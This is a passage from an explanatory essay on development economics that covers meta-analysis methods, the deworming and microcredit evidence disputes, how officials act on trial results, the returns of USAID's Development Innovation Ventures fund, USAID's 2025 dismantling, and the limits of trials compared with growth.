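2.8 × √(2/10) = 1.25 SD

The SD here measures how much average outcomes differ between sites. A trial of that size could have detected a transformation but would probably have missed a moderate improvement. Surveying sites before the project began and pairing similar sites before the draw would each have made the trial more sensitive. Even without a lottery, the project could have picked comparison sites in 2005 and surveyed them from the start. Bendavid, a Stanford physician who studies global health, called the failure to do so "a wasted opportunity" in Stanford FSI's *The fog of development*.

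## What do systematic reviews add, and do results hold in new places?

A trial can give the wrong answer by chance even if nobody makes a mistake. *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (Ravallion 2020) describes a Danish study that randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups and then did nothing to either. After 18 months, the groups' death rates differed by an amount that chance would produce only about three times in 1,000. If one group had been taking a vitamin, the vitamin would have appeared to change the death rate.

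Systematic reviews reduce this risk by combining several trials, and they can also show how much a programme's effect varies between places.

### How a review works

*Deworming school children in low- and middle-income countries* (2019) is a typical systematic review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Intestinal worms are common in poor tropical areas, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that schools in many of them regularly give every child deworming drugs without testing for infection first. The reviewers asked whether this improves children's growth, haemoglobin, thinking skills, schooling and survival.

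The reviewers first decided to include only randomized or nearly randomized trials that compared the drugs with a placebo or no treatment in children up to 16. They then searched medical databases, trial registers and reference lists up to September 2018 and found 51 trials that qualified.

At least two reviewers independently assessed each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that something in its design had distorted the result. For instance, fieldworkers may record attendance more generously at schools they know have received the drugs. Finally, the reviewers combined the estimates and used a standard scale called GRADE to rate how certain they were about each outcome.

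### Separating chance from real differences

The simplest way to combine trials is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that the programme has the same true effect everywhere. It weights each trial by 1 ÷ s², where s is the trial's standard error, so precise trials count for more. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between places:

result of a trial = μ + u + e

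Here μ is the average true effect, u is the difference between that place's true effect and the average, and e is sampling error. If τ² is the variance of u, each trial's weight becomes 1 ÷ (s² + τ²).

To estimate τ², reviewers check whether the k results are more spread out than chance would make them. They square each trial's distance from the fixed-effect average, divide by s², and add up the answers to get Q. If the true effect is the same everywhere, Q should be about k − 1. The excess gives the share of the variation that reflects real differences, known as I², and τ² itself:

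I² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ Q

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] ÷ [Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw], where w = 1 ÷ s²

The table applies this to four deworming trials from the data in *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024). At least three-quarters of the children in each place had worms.

| | Effect on weight (kg) | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.05 | 0.06 | 54% | 29% |
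| Uganda | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24% | 27% |
| Guatemala | 0.13 | 0.11 | 16% | 25% |
| Kenya | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 19% |

The fixed-effect average is 0.14 kg. Q is 20.1, compared with about 3 expected from chance alone, so I² is 85% and τ² is 0.053. The random-effects average is 0.26 kg, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.51.

The average nearly doubles because the Kenyan trial's weight triples. If effects really vary between countries, even a very precise result from Vietnam is weak evidence about other countries, so the method weights the four trials more equally. Without Kenya, the average is 0.09 kg and there is no sign of real differences among the remaining three trials.

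Someone who wants to know what would happen in a fifth country needs a wider range, because that country has its own u:

0.26 ± 1.96 × √(0.053 + 0.13²) = −0.26 to 0.78 kg

With only four trials even this range is too narrow, since τ² is itself a rough estimate.

### Seven microcredit trials

Rachael Meager used a more elaborate version of this method in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019). She combined household data from seven trials, six published together in 2015 and an earlier one in the Philippines. Her Bayesian hierarchical model jointly estimates the effect in each place, the average effect and the variation between places. It pulls each place's estimate towards the average, with the strongest pull on the noisiest estimates.

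The average effects she found were small and might be negligible, and about 60% of the variation between the trials was sampling error. So if one lender's trial showed profits rising by $10 a month more than the average trial, the best guess is that its true effect was about $4 a month above average. Anyone who compared the separate results and concluded that microcredit works in some countries and fails in others would have been relying mostly on sampling error.

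Households that already had a business saw larger but more varied effects. In a 2022 paper, Meager estimated effects across the distribution of profits and found almost none for most of it. Gains at the top were possibly large but very uncertain, because the data there are thin. Such gains would fit the success stories of the few borrowers who made microcredit famous.

### How well does one result predict the next?

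Microcredit seems to be one of the more consistent programmes. Eva Vivalt, in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, someone who used the existing results to predict the direction of the effect in another study would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

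Predictions of effect size were less accurate. The typical error was about 2.5 times the average effect, so if a programme raised scores by 0.1 SD on average, a prediction for another study would typically be off by about 0.25 SD. Some of her categories are broad, and two programmes called "conditional cash transfers" may be very different. Accounting for differences between the studies explained part of the variation.

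An average can hide how much results vary. Pritchett (2023), in *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice*, gives the example of an expert panel that advised governments on education in 2020. The option on its list with the highest average cost-effectiveness was giving families information about the quality, costs and benefits of education. That average came from two studies, one of which found almost no effect and the other an enormous return for very little money. A government that adopted the policy had no good reason to expect a result between the two.

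### The same contract from a different employer

Vivalt also found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them than when charities or academics did. Kenya's contract teachers are the best-known case. Schools hire these teachers for a fixed term and pay them less than permanent staff, and the risk of losing the job gives them a reason to turn up and teach. In charity-run trials in western Kenya and India, contract teachers had raised test scores, and the Kenyan government planned to hire 18,000 of them.

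*Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018) describes a trial that Tessa Bold and colleagues built into the national scheme. In 192 schools across the country, they randomly assigned which schools got a contract teacher and whether the charity World Vision or the government ran the scheme there. Scores rose by about 0.18 SD where World Vision ran it, but the same contract had no effect where the government did.

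Because the researchers randomized who ran the scheme, selection bias can't explain the gap, but the reasons for it are less certain. Differences in teachers' qualifications and other recorded traits explained little of it. Teachers in the government-run version often waited longer for their pay, and the teachers' union opposed temporary contracts. The government eventually agreed to give contract teachers permanent jobs, and teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about a year of poor performance.

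The earlier trials were valid, but they measured what happens when a charity employs the teachers. A review that averaged their results would have given the Kenyan government a precise estimate for a charity's programme rather than its own.

### When a weaker local estimate does better

Suppose the government of Guatemala wants to know how much its workers would gain by moving to the United States. It can compare migrants with similar people at home, which risks selection bias, or use a trustworthy result from another country. Pritchett and Justin Sandefur have argued since 2014 that the result from the other country can easily be the less accurate of the two.

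A study of a visa lottery for Tongans who wanted to work in New Zealand offers one such result. It found that moving multiplied a worker's wage by 3.63. An ordinary regression comparing Tongan migrants with similar people at home gave 4.83, which was 1.2 too high. For Guatemalans moving to the United States, the ordinary comparison gives about 3.2. The government could use the same lottery to correct this estimate in either direction. It should raise the estimate to 3.63 if it assumes that moving has the same effect on Guatemalans' wages as on Tongans', but lower it to 2.0 if it assumes that the ordinary comparison is again 1.2 too high.

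Statisticians often judge an estimate by its expected squared error, which is its bias squared plus its variance. Ravallion points out that an unbiased method doesn't always have the smallest error. The error in an average borrowed from elsewhere comes from how much the true effect varies between countries, while the error in a local regression comes mainly from its bias. Pritchett compared the two methods for migration from 42 countries to the United States, and for 29 estimates of how much more pupils learn in private schools. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

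| Method of prediction | Migrants' wages (multiple of home wage) | Private schools (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect across all countries | 3.26 | 0.24 |
| Each country's own regression | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Own regression minus the average bias | 1.48 | 0.10 |

Pritchett and Sandefur had earlier made the same comparison with the microcredit trials. Pritchett puts the overall score at three to nil against relying on rigorous evidence, but the results are more mixed than that. In the microcredit data, the local regressions always did better for business profits, but did slightly worse for household spending once all six trials were available. For private schools, they do better than the average only when Morocco is included, and slightly worse without it.

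The comparison also favours the local regressions. Nobody has run trials in all these countries, so Pritchett estimated the true effect by adjusting each country's own regression, assuming that unmeasured differences between people matter about as much as measured ones. The regression and his estimate of the true effect therefore come from the same data and share many of the same errors. If selection bias is worse than he assumed, the local regressions are less accurate than the comparison suggests.

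His argument is most convincing when effects are large and vary a lot, as with migration. For flip charts in Kenya, by contrast, bias probably accounted for nearly all of the local estimate.

The best reply to Pritchett comes from his own table, where the most accurate method in both columns is to correct the local estimate for the average bias. Measuring that bias takes rigorous studies. Few defenders of trials would apply a raw average anyway. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL, in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017), recommend breaking a programme into the steps by which it is supposed to work. Local data can show whether the conditions for each step hold, trials from many countries can show how people tend to behave, and local knowledge can show whether anyone can deliver the programme. In Kenya, this approach would have led officials to ask whether the government could pay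 contract teachers on time and refuse to renew the contract of a bad one.

Pritchett's own position is similar. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (2021), he says officials should judge how relevant rigorous evidence is to their case, not ignore it. But he adds that once they have to make such judgements, "doing science" loses much of its appeal over relying on practitioners' experience. Bates and Glennerster's method doesn't really answer this objection, because it depends on the same sort of judgement.

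### One deworming trial, three analyses

The longest dispute over how to interpret a body of trials began with a deworming trial in the part of Kenya where Kremer had tested textbooks. Kremer and Edward Miguel worked with the same charity in 75 schools. A third of the schools started deworming in 1998, a third in 1999 and the rest in 2001. Pupils got the drugs and lessons on avoiding worms, and fieldworkers made unannounced visits to check attendance.

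Miguel and Kremer published the results in 2004. Worm infections fell sharply and attendance rose, but exam scores did not improve. Untreated children also seemed to benefit. They estimated that attendance among treated children rose by 7.5 percentage points, including these spillovers.

The evaluation funder 3ie later paid a team of epidemiologists to check the study. In *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) repeated the original methods and confirmed the gain of about 5.5 points within treated schools. But they also found coding errors, including a cap of 12 on the number of nearby schools used to calculate how many pupils lived around each school. With the errors corrected, the total gain fell to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

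In *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) accepted the corrections but not the implication. They still found a spillover of 2.3 points for schools within 3 km of treated ones, though the evidence was weaker than before. The estimate for schools 3 to 6 km away was negative and imprecise, and including it lowered the total.

The same epidemiologists (Davey, Aiken and colleagues, 2015) then analysed the data using their own methods in a second paper, *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*. Taking each year separately, they found that attendance was 5.5 points higher in treated schools in the first year (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 12.4) and 2.2 points higher in the second (−4.0 to 8.3). Neither difference was statistically significant. When they pooled the years in a regression,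 the evidence for a gain became very strong, but the pooled effect was bigger than the effect in either year alone.

That is suspicious, since an average should lie between the numbers that go into it. Davey and colleagues suggest that the cause is the 25 schools that began treatment in 1999. The pooled model compares those schools with themselves a year earlier, and that comparison is not randomized. Davey and colleagues concluded that there was some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias.

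Hicks and colleagues objected that splitting the data in two makes a real effect easy to miss. They left out the 25 schools that switched and found that attendance was 5.9 points higher in schools treated in both years than in schools treated in neither. The probability of a gap that large by chance was 3.6%. This is their best answer because it avoids the before-and-after comparison. But they chose the test after seeing the data and in defence of their own study, and the probability rises to 5.0% if they date the treatment as Davey and colleagues did.

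The trial is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the package improved attendance. It can't show that the drugs were responsible, because the schools also got hygiene lessons and everyone knew who was in the programme.

### Fifty trials, two verdicts

Cochrane's review of deworming trials concluded that there was "quite substantial evidence of no benefit" from treating all children for haemoglobin, cognition, school performance and mortality, and that the effect on weight was unclear. *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, from the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews evidence on social policy, used individual records for 31,945 participants from 19 of 41 eligible trials. It also found little effect on nutrition or cognition, although children with heavy infections may benefit more.

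Croke and colleagues, who include Kremer and Miguel, concluded the opposite. They found that in places where over 20% are infected, treating everyone makes children heavier and slightly taller at very low cost.

Cochrane and Croke and colleagues differ much less in their estimates than in their conclusions. Before any split by date, Cochrane's average weight gain from repeated treatment was 0.11 kg (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24), and Croke and colleagues' was 0.14 kg (0.05 to 0.23). Croke and colleagues got a narrower interval because they included five studies that Cochrane's analysis had left out and used different, often more precise, estimates from eight others.

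The two teams also disagreed about old trials. Cochrane's reviewers pointed out that worm infections have become less severe, and that trials published since 2000 show an average gain of only 0.02 kg. Croke and colleagues replied that the reviewers chose the 2000 cut-off arbitrarily, after seeing the data, and that if severity matters, it makes more sense to sort the trials by infection. Their own cut-off of 20% comes from existing WHO advice, so they had less room to pick a convenient one.

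Cochrane's reviewers were right to worry about two old trials with huge effects, though. One is the Kenyan trial in the worked example above, and the other found a gain of 0.98 kg in an Indian district where about 8% of children had worms. If only infected children benefited, they must have gained an average of 0.98 ÷ 0.08, or about 12 kg each. Even if the tests missed half the infections, the average would be about 6 kg, which is hard to believe for a deworming tablet.

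But Croke and colleagues' main estimate is still 0.15 kg without that Indian trial, which they excluded because its infection rate was below 20%. It also stays significant after dropping any two of the 21 estimates, including Kenya's. Their case on weight is stronger, though a reader could reasonably disagree, because no formula can decide whether a trial from 1993 is relevant to a school today. Combining trials still requires someone to judge which ones to include and where the results apply.

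Both sides agree that children who are known to have worms should get treatment, as the Center for Global Development noted during the 2015 dispute. If those children benefit, treating everyone must produce at least a small average gain, unless the drugs harm the others, and they have very few side effects. Testing costs four to ten times as much as treatment. The practical question is therefore whether a small average gain is worth a small price. Croke and colleagues calculate that $1,000 of deworming adds about 145 kg in total across all the children treated, against 6 kg for school meals. (School meals have other benefits, such as not being hungry.)

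### Twenty years later

The main argument for deworming is that it changes children's lives, beyond a weight gain of 150 grams. Most of the evidence for this comes from following up Miguel and Kremer's pupils. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues found in *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* that pupils who had received two to three extra years of treatment spent 14% more as adults and earned 13% more per hour. Miguel reports in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* that their children were 23% less likely to die before age five.

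These would be very large returns on a few cheap pills. But the results all come from the same 75 schools, so they aren't independent evidence, as results from separate trials would be. If the treated schools happened to have slightly more promising pupils in 1998, every follow-up would reflect that difference. It is also odd that a treatment with small effects on weight and none on exam scores should raise wages by 13%.

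Some evidence from elsewhere also suggests that deworming has long-term benefits. Hicks and colleagues cite a Ugandan study in which children with more years of deworming had higher test scores seven or eight years later. They also cite a study that found 17% higher adult incomes after a campaign against hookworm in the American South in the early 1900s. Cochrane's 2015 review left out the American study because it wasn't a randomized trial, and left out the Ugandan study and the early Kenyan follow-ups because no journal had yet published them. Those rules are sensible in general, but here they excluded nearly all the evidence on long-term effects, which matter most.

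The organisations that use this evidence remain divided. The WHO still recommends mass treatment, and J-PAL, in *“Deworming days” at school are something to celebrate*, describes the pills as helping children stay in school, learn more and earn more as adults. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, continued to recommend deworming to donors in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015). In 2022 it removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities because it had begun to require a high likelihood of substantial impact (Green, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, 2022).

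Someone can doubt that deworming has large effects and still think it worth funding. If three years of pills cost $2 and there is a one in ten chance that they add $100 to a child's later income, the expected gain is $10. That chance is hard to estimate. GiveWell, for example, has to decide whether the follow-ups at 10, 15 and 20 years are noisy measurements of one lasting effect or show an effect that is fading, and it calls its answer a "qualitative and highly subjective assessment." SoGive's *Red-Teaming GiveWell's Recommendation of Mass Deworming* raises the separate possibility that some dewormed children earn more by getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. The trial could not have detected that loss if those people were outside the study.

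There is also some doubt about how many extra children get the pills. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) examined a grant that supported school deworming in India and found large discrepancies between the charity's data and the government's. GiveWell had not paid for surveys of how many children were being treated before the charity's work began, so it could not reliably measure how many more were treated because of the grant.

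## Did policymakers change course when the evidence came?

A trial result improves policy only if somebody in charge hears about it, believes it and acts differently. Economists have also tested these steps in experiments with officials as the subjects.

### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who controls much of local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments at conferences where thousands of local officials meet.

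The first tested whether officials want evidence. The researchers asked 764 of them, about half of whom were mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. Each official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a trial of such a programme had found. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. They would give up more for a large study than a small one, but no more for a study from Colombia or Jamaica than for one from the United States.

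Officials who saw a result shifted their estimates about a third of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 0.4 SD and then read about a trial that found 0.1 would typically then expect about 0.3. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials resisted bad news more than good news.

The first experiment used lottery tickets rather than town budgets, and beliefs that changed on a tablet at a conference may not last. The second experiment therefore measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters are cheap, and in a trial in Peru they had raised tax compliance by 10%, or by 20% if they added that most people pay on time. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

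Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending reminders. In the comparison group, 32% of towns were. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised it by only about 3.8 points.

This is good evidence that a lack of information holds some mayors back. The research itself may not be what persuaded them, because the session also explained how the letters work and showed an example. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well. If the mayors who attended had started out like the rest, about 58% of them still sent no reminders a year or two after hearing that reminders work.

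### How officials read a result

Officials who want evidence may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023) measured this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* by surveying 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

Each person spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw some invented study results, and then did it again. Bayes' rule gives the correct amount to move:

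new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

If someone expects a gain of 3 percentage points, with an SD of 1, and a study with a standard error of 1 finds a gain of 5, then k is 0.5 and the new estimate is 4. If the study's standard error is 2, k falls to 0.2 and the new estimate is 3.4.

People moved further when the result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the result was, though the evidence for this was noisier and statistically significant in only one of the three main regressions. Many answers didn't fit the formula. Only 55% of the estimates of k lay between 0 and 1. In the rest, people either overshot the new result or moved away from it.

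Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect someone who reads six studies of cash transfers, about as many as exist on a typical topic. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 points where an unbiased reader would expect 4.1, and their range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow. The overconfidence is more serious than the small error in the expected effect, because someone who is already sure has little reason to ask for another study.

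Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, even though they knew less about the programmes. But they didn't seem more biased than researchers in how they used new results. Their optimism wasn't obviously wrong, since their expectations were similar to the spread of results in studies of cash transfers.

The participants also divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money, and those who saw wide confidence intervals gave them 8.4 points less. So participants responded to imprecision when allocating money, even if they handled it badly when stating beliefs. They also handled it better when Vivalt and Coville told them a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval, which fits the Brazilian officials'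 preference for large studies.

Many officials may judge a study's quality only by its size. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. An official with these preferences would have had no reason to doubt the misleading early estimate for flip charts in Kenya.

### Trials that cities ran themselves

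If ignorance and misreading were the main obstacles, governments should nearly always act on the results of their own trials. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) checked this for 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay their traffic fines. On average, the new versions raised the outcome the city cared about from 15% to about 17%.

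This evidence was unusually easy to use, because the cities had chosen the problem, helped write the letter, cleared it with their lawyers and received a short report on the results. Starting in 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved to ask whether it had kept the new version, and only 27% had.

| | Share of trials in which the city adopted the new version |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
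| Did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| Did significantly better | 30% |
| Trial changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% |
| Trial used a new letter or email | 12% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version that had done worse as one that had clearly worked. The gap was 5 percentage points, but with 73 trials the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so strong results could matter a good deal more than the table suggests. Even among the third of trials with the largest effects, though, cities adopted only 38%.

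Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. Researchers and staff of similar units had predicted a gap of 11 points between existing and new letters, and the real gap was 55. Routine probably explains this. A city that already sends a fine notice every month only has to change the wording, but if the trial created a new letter, somebody has to decide to send it again, find the staff and schedule it, and in most cases nobody did.

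Cities didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so something else could explain the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues checked the obvious alternatives and found that the gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. It was just as large between trials within the same city, so it doesn't arise only because better-run cities already had more letters. People hadn't forgotten their results either. Of 15 staff members who recalled them, 14 did so correctly. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, priority from their leaders came near the top, and stronger evidence and reminders came last.

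DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got about a third of the possible benefit from their own trials. They also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found that the session had persuaded more mayors in towns already sending taxpayers some kind of message, though other explanations fit that pattern too.

Together, these experiments suggest that inertia is the biggest obstacle to evidence changing policy, at least when the change is cheap and nobody opposes it. Demand for evidence looks fairly strong, and policymakers make only modest errors in interpreting it. But a tax reminder doesn't threaten anyone's job or contradict what a minister promised voters. None of these studies tested how policymakers respond to unwelcome evidence, when an agency's incentives to avoid evaluation would matter most.

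### Seventeen dollars for one

Trials could pay for themselves even if officials ignore most results, as long as a few spread widely. The best-known attempt to check this concerns Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund that Kremer helped found in 2010 at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the American government's main aid agency. Anyone could apply. DIV gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test and up to $15 million to expand something that had worked.

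Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, presents an estimate that he and three colleagues made for the fund's early portfolio of 41 innovations. Putting a value on all 41 would have been very expensive, so they took a shortcut. They added up the benefits of five innovations that had reached more than a million people and had good data, counted the other 36 as worth nothing, and divided by the cost of the whole portfolio:

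$281 million ÷ $16 million ≈ 17.6

For each of the five innovations, the benefit is the number of people reached, times the net benefit per person, times DIV's share of the money invested in developing it. One was cheap reading glasses. A trial had found that glasses made Indian tea pickers 22% more productive. Kremer and his colleagues assumed that each of the 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries brought half that gain. They credited DIV, which had invested $430,000, with 5% of the benefit, or $31.8 million.

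The glasses alone cover the portfolio's cost about twice over. Another of the five, stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to complain about bad driving, brought in $2.6 million, more than ten times what DIV spent on them but only 1% of the total. The other three (water treatment dispensers, software for health workers and digital monitoring of attendance) must account for nearly 90%. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this pattern to venture capital, where a handful of "superstar" successes pay for everything else.

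The estimate leaves out every benefit after 2019, anything the other innovations achieved, and the value of learning what doesn't work, all of which would raise it. But the most important omission could lower it. As Kremer acknowledges, the method doesn't measure what would have happened without DIV's funding. If DIV had not paid for the glasses trial, another funder might have, and millions of people might have got their glasses anyway. Dividing the credit by share of investment avoids counting the same benefit twice, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on DIV.

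That flaw would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion. To break even, DIV needed to have caused only 6% of the benefits credited to it (1 ÷ 17). The claim that the fund was worth its cost deserves much more trust than the exact ratio. Kremer, as he discloses, was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. The ratio also tends to rise over time because the costs are in the past while the benefits accumulate, as the Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* points out about its own similar calculation. An early estimate for DIV was 5 to 1, and DIV Fund's *Testing bright ideas* now advertises 39 to 1. Still, DIV could have failed this test, because it set a target of a 15% social rate of return at the start. Duflo and Kremer put the actual return above 143%.

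DIV was also a small part of USAID. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, it received $30 million in the 2021 budget, about 0.1% of the agency's money. It had little influence on USAID's country offices, and impact evaluations of the agency's other work were rare. For over a decade, most of the agency did not adopt DIV's way of choosing programmes, even though it had produced very high returns.

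### A claim that nobody had tested

That was fairly typical. In 2020 Manning, Goldman and Hernández Licona, who had long experience of running and using evaluations, looked back at the gap that Savedoff and colleagues had described in 2006. In *The impact of impact evaluation*, they found that researchers were now producing more than 500 impact evaluations a year. Some countries, including Mexico, Colombia and South Africa, had set up institutions that helped officials use them.

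But donors still paid for most of the studies and often chose ones that would answer their own questions. Researchers from rich countries usually led the work. Politicians' willingness to take evidence seriously varied even within one country. Studies of single programmes often helped the people running those programmes, but fewer studies changed anyone's thinking about a broad approach. Nobody kept good track of whether governments used the results, so it is hard to say how much good the 500 studies a year were doing.

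Pritchett had made a harsher version of this point after attending J-PAL's tenth anniversary party. In the Center for Global Development's *An Homage to the Randomistas* (2014), he called the movement "faith-based." He argued that its supporters had never tested the promise they used to raise money, which was that rigorous evidence would lead to better policy and so to better lives, not just to better academic papers.

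He argued that they could have looked for evidence before they started. By the time J-PAL opened, there were some 35 years of American social experiments to examine, on subjects such as health insurance and policing. If those experiments had greatly improved American policy, it would have been the obvious thing to tell donors, yet the subject hardly came up. (He also pointed out that countries had grown rich without trials, which is a separate argument about what trials can influence.)

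The charge was largely fair in 2014. It is less fair now, because the Brazilian experiment tested one step in the process and found that hearing about research led some mayors to change a policy. The DIV estimate covers more of the steps but has no counterfactual. A direct test of the whole promise would need something like a lottery that gives some government departments a team to help them find and use evidence, and a comparison years later of how the people served by the winning and losing departments were doing. DellaVigna and colleagues' results suggest that such a team should spend much of its time on budgets and schedules.

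### The end of USAID

Manning and colleagues had also warned that a few agencies and foundations paid for most evaluations, so the number of evaluations could fall sharply if even some of these funders changed their policies. Five years later, one of the largest did.

USAID had recently been taking evidence more seriously. In November 2022 it hired its first chief economist, Dean Karlan, who had helped to run the graduation trials. NPR (2025) reports that his office of more than 30 people advised on designing cost-effective programmes. According to Statecraft's *How to fix foreign aid*, the office moved $1.7 billion towards programmes with stronger evidence.

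Early in 2025 the new Trump administration began to dismantle USAID. Karlan resigned on 25 February. The next day the government cancelled thousands of contracts, including some with J-PAL's researchers and regional offices, as J-PAL describes in *Reflecting on the end of USAID*. By March it had ended 5,341 projects and left 898 running, according to I4DI's *US Foreign Assistance Cuts* (2025). USAID's new spending commitments fell by 43% in a year, from $35.4 billion to $20.3 billion, according to DevelopmentAid's *One year on*.

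The government also shut down the website where USAID kept its evaluations, but outsiders saved many of them. AidData's *Before reimagining development data, remember what we’ve learned* describes a free, publicly searchable archive of about 4,500 reports published between 2000 and 2023. Devex's *The race to salvage USAID’s institutional memory* reports that I4DI, a development consultancy, accidentally helped preserve the evaluations by releasing an AI tool for searching them a few months before the cuts. Unfinished trials are harder to rescue than old reports, because a study that loses its funding halfway may never produce a result, even if the researchers have already paid for the first survey.

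DIV closed along with the agency. The Center for Global Development reports that by then it had made 327 investments in 53 countries and paid for more than 150 randomized trials. Its former leaders raised $20 million from private donors to help innovators who had lost their grants. In February 2026 they relaunched it as an independent charity with $48 million in all, according to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026).

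### Would more evidence have saved it?

In *More evidence won't save development*, Todd Moss doubts that another hundred studies, or another thousand, would have persuaded Republicans in Congress to protect USAID. He disagrees with people who want to rebuild American aid and think more trials might persuade sceptics to spend political effort defending it. He would rather interview the members of Congress who used to champion aid and find out why they stopped. One reader of his essay added the example of PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, which suffered deep cuts despite its well-documented success in saving lives.

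DIV did have supporters in both parties, and from 2018 Congress reserved money for it every year. Mark Green, who ran USAID in Donald Trump's first term, endorsed the new fund, and a recent State Department bill includes language that could revive something like it inside the government. Private donors replaced part of DIV's money within about a year, and its record presumably helped persuade them.

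But these examples mostly concern people who had already decided to spend money on aid and wanted to spend it well. Evidence seems to have some influence on them. Moss's point is about people deciding whether to have an aid agency at all, and he is probably right about them. Congress's support for DIV didn't keep it open, and Karlan's office lasted less than three years. The trials weren't necessarily a waste, though, because a study that moves money from a useless programme to a good one was useful even if a later government cancels both.

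Researchers could check part of this with existing records. If evidence protected projects at all, those supported by a good evaluation should have been more likely to be among the 898 that survived the first round of cuts. Researchers would have to compare projects of the same kind, because evaluators have studied health far more than most other fields, and officials may have had other reasons to spare or cancel health projects.

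## What could trials not settle about development?

Some of the fastest falls in extreme poverty in history were in China, Indonesia and Vietnam, and nearly all of the reduction came from growth in typical incomes. In China, growth also had to offset rising inequality. No trial could have tested the policies behind that growth, because they apply to whole countries.

In *Randomizing Development*, Pritchett (2019) thinks economists should be embarrassed by some of the trials they propose. His main example is Blattman's proposal for a six-country trial comparing gifts of chickens with gifts of cash, which Blattman called "the best investment we could make to fight world poverty" and Pritchett calls madness. Pritchett wants economists to study national development, by which he means a whole country acquiring a more productive economy, a more responsive government, more capable public bodies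 and more equal treatment of its citizens.

### How much poverty does growth explain?

Pritchett used 389 national estimates of household consumption to test how well a country's median, the consumption of the person in the middle, predicts its poverty rate. For poverty lines of $1.90, $3.20 and $5.50 a day, the median accounted for 98.3 to 98.8% of the variation. That leaves less than 2% for everything else, including anti-poverty programmes. The table gives his calculations for a typical country in the poorest quarter.

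| | People living on less than $1.90 a day |
|---|---|
| Typical country | 72.2% |
| Same median, but poverty one SD lower than the median predicts | 68.6% |
| Growth 0.2 percentage points a year faster for 20 years | 67.8% |
| Growth 2 percentage points a year faster for 20 years | 35.9% |

He finds much the same for a broad index of social progress that covers health, schooling, safety and rights. Mozambique scores about 30 out of 100. It would score 36 if it did unusually well for its level of national development, but 56 if it improved by one standard deviation on income, government effectiveness and democracy.

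The link between median consumption and poverty is partly arithmetic, since both numbers come from the same survey. If the median is below the poverty line, more than half the population must be poor. Pritchett replies that programmes could in theory have raised the consumption of the poorest without changing the median, but that this has rarely happened on a large scale. That describes the past fairly, but most poor countries have spent little on such programmes, so his figures can't show what a much larger or better one would do.

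They also don't show that anyone knows how to produce growth. Pritchett argues that the odds can be poor and growth research still worth paying for. Suppose economists advise ten very poor countries, nine of them gain nothing, and one grows 2 points faster for 20 years. The average fall in poverty across the ten is:

(72.2 − 35.9) ÷ 10 = 3.6 percentage points

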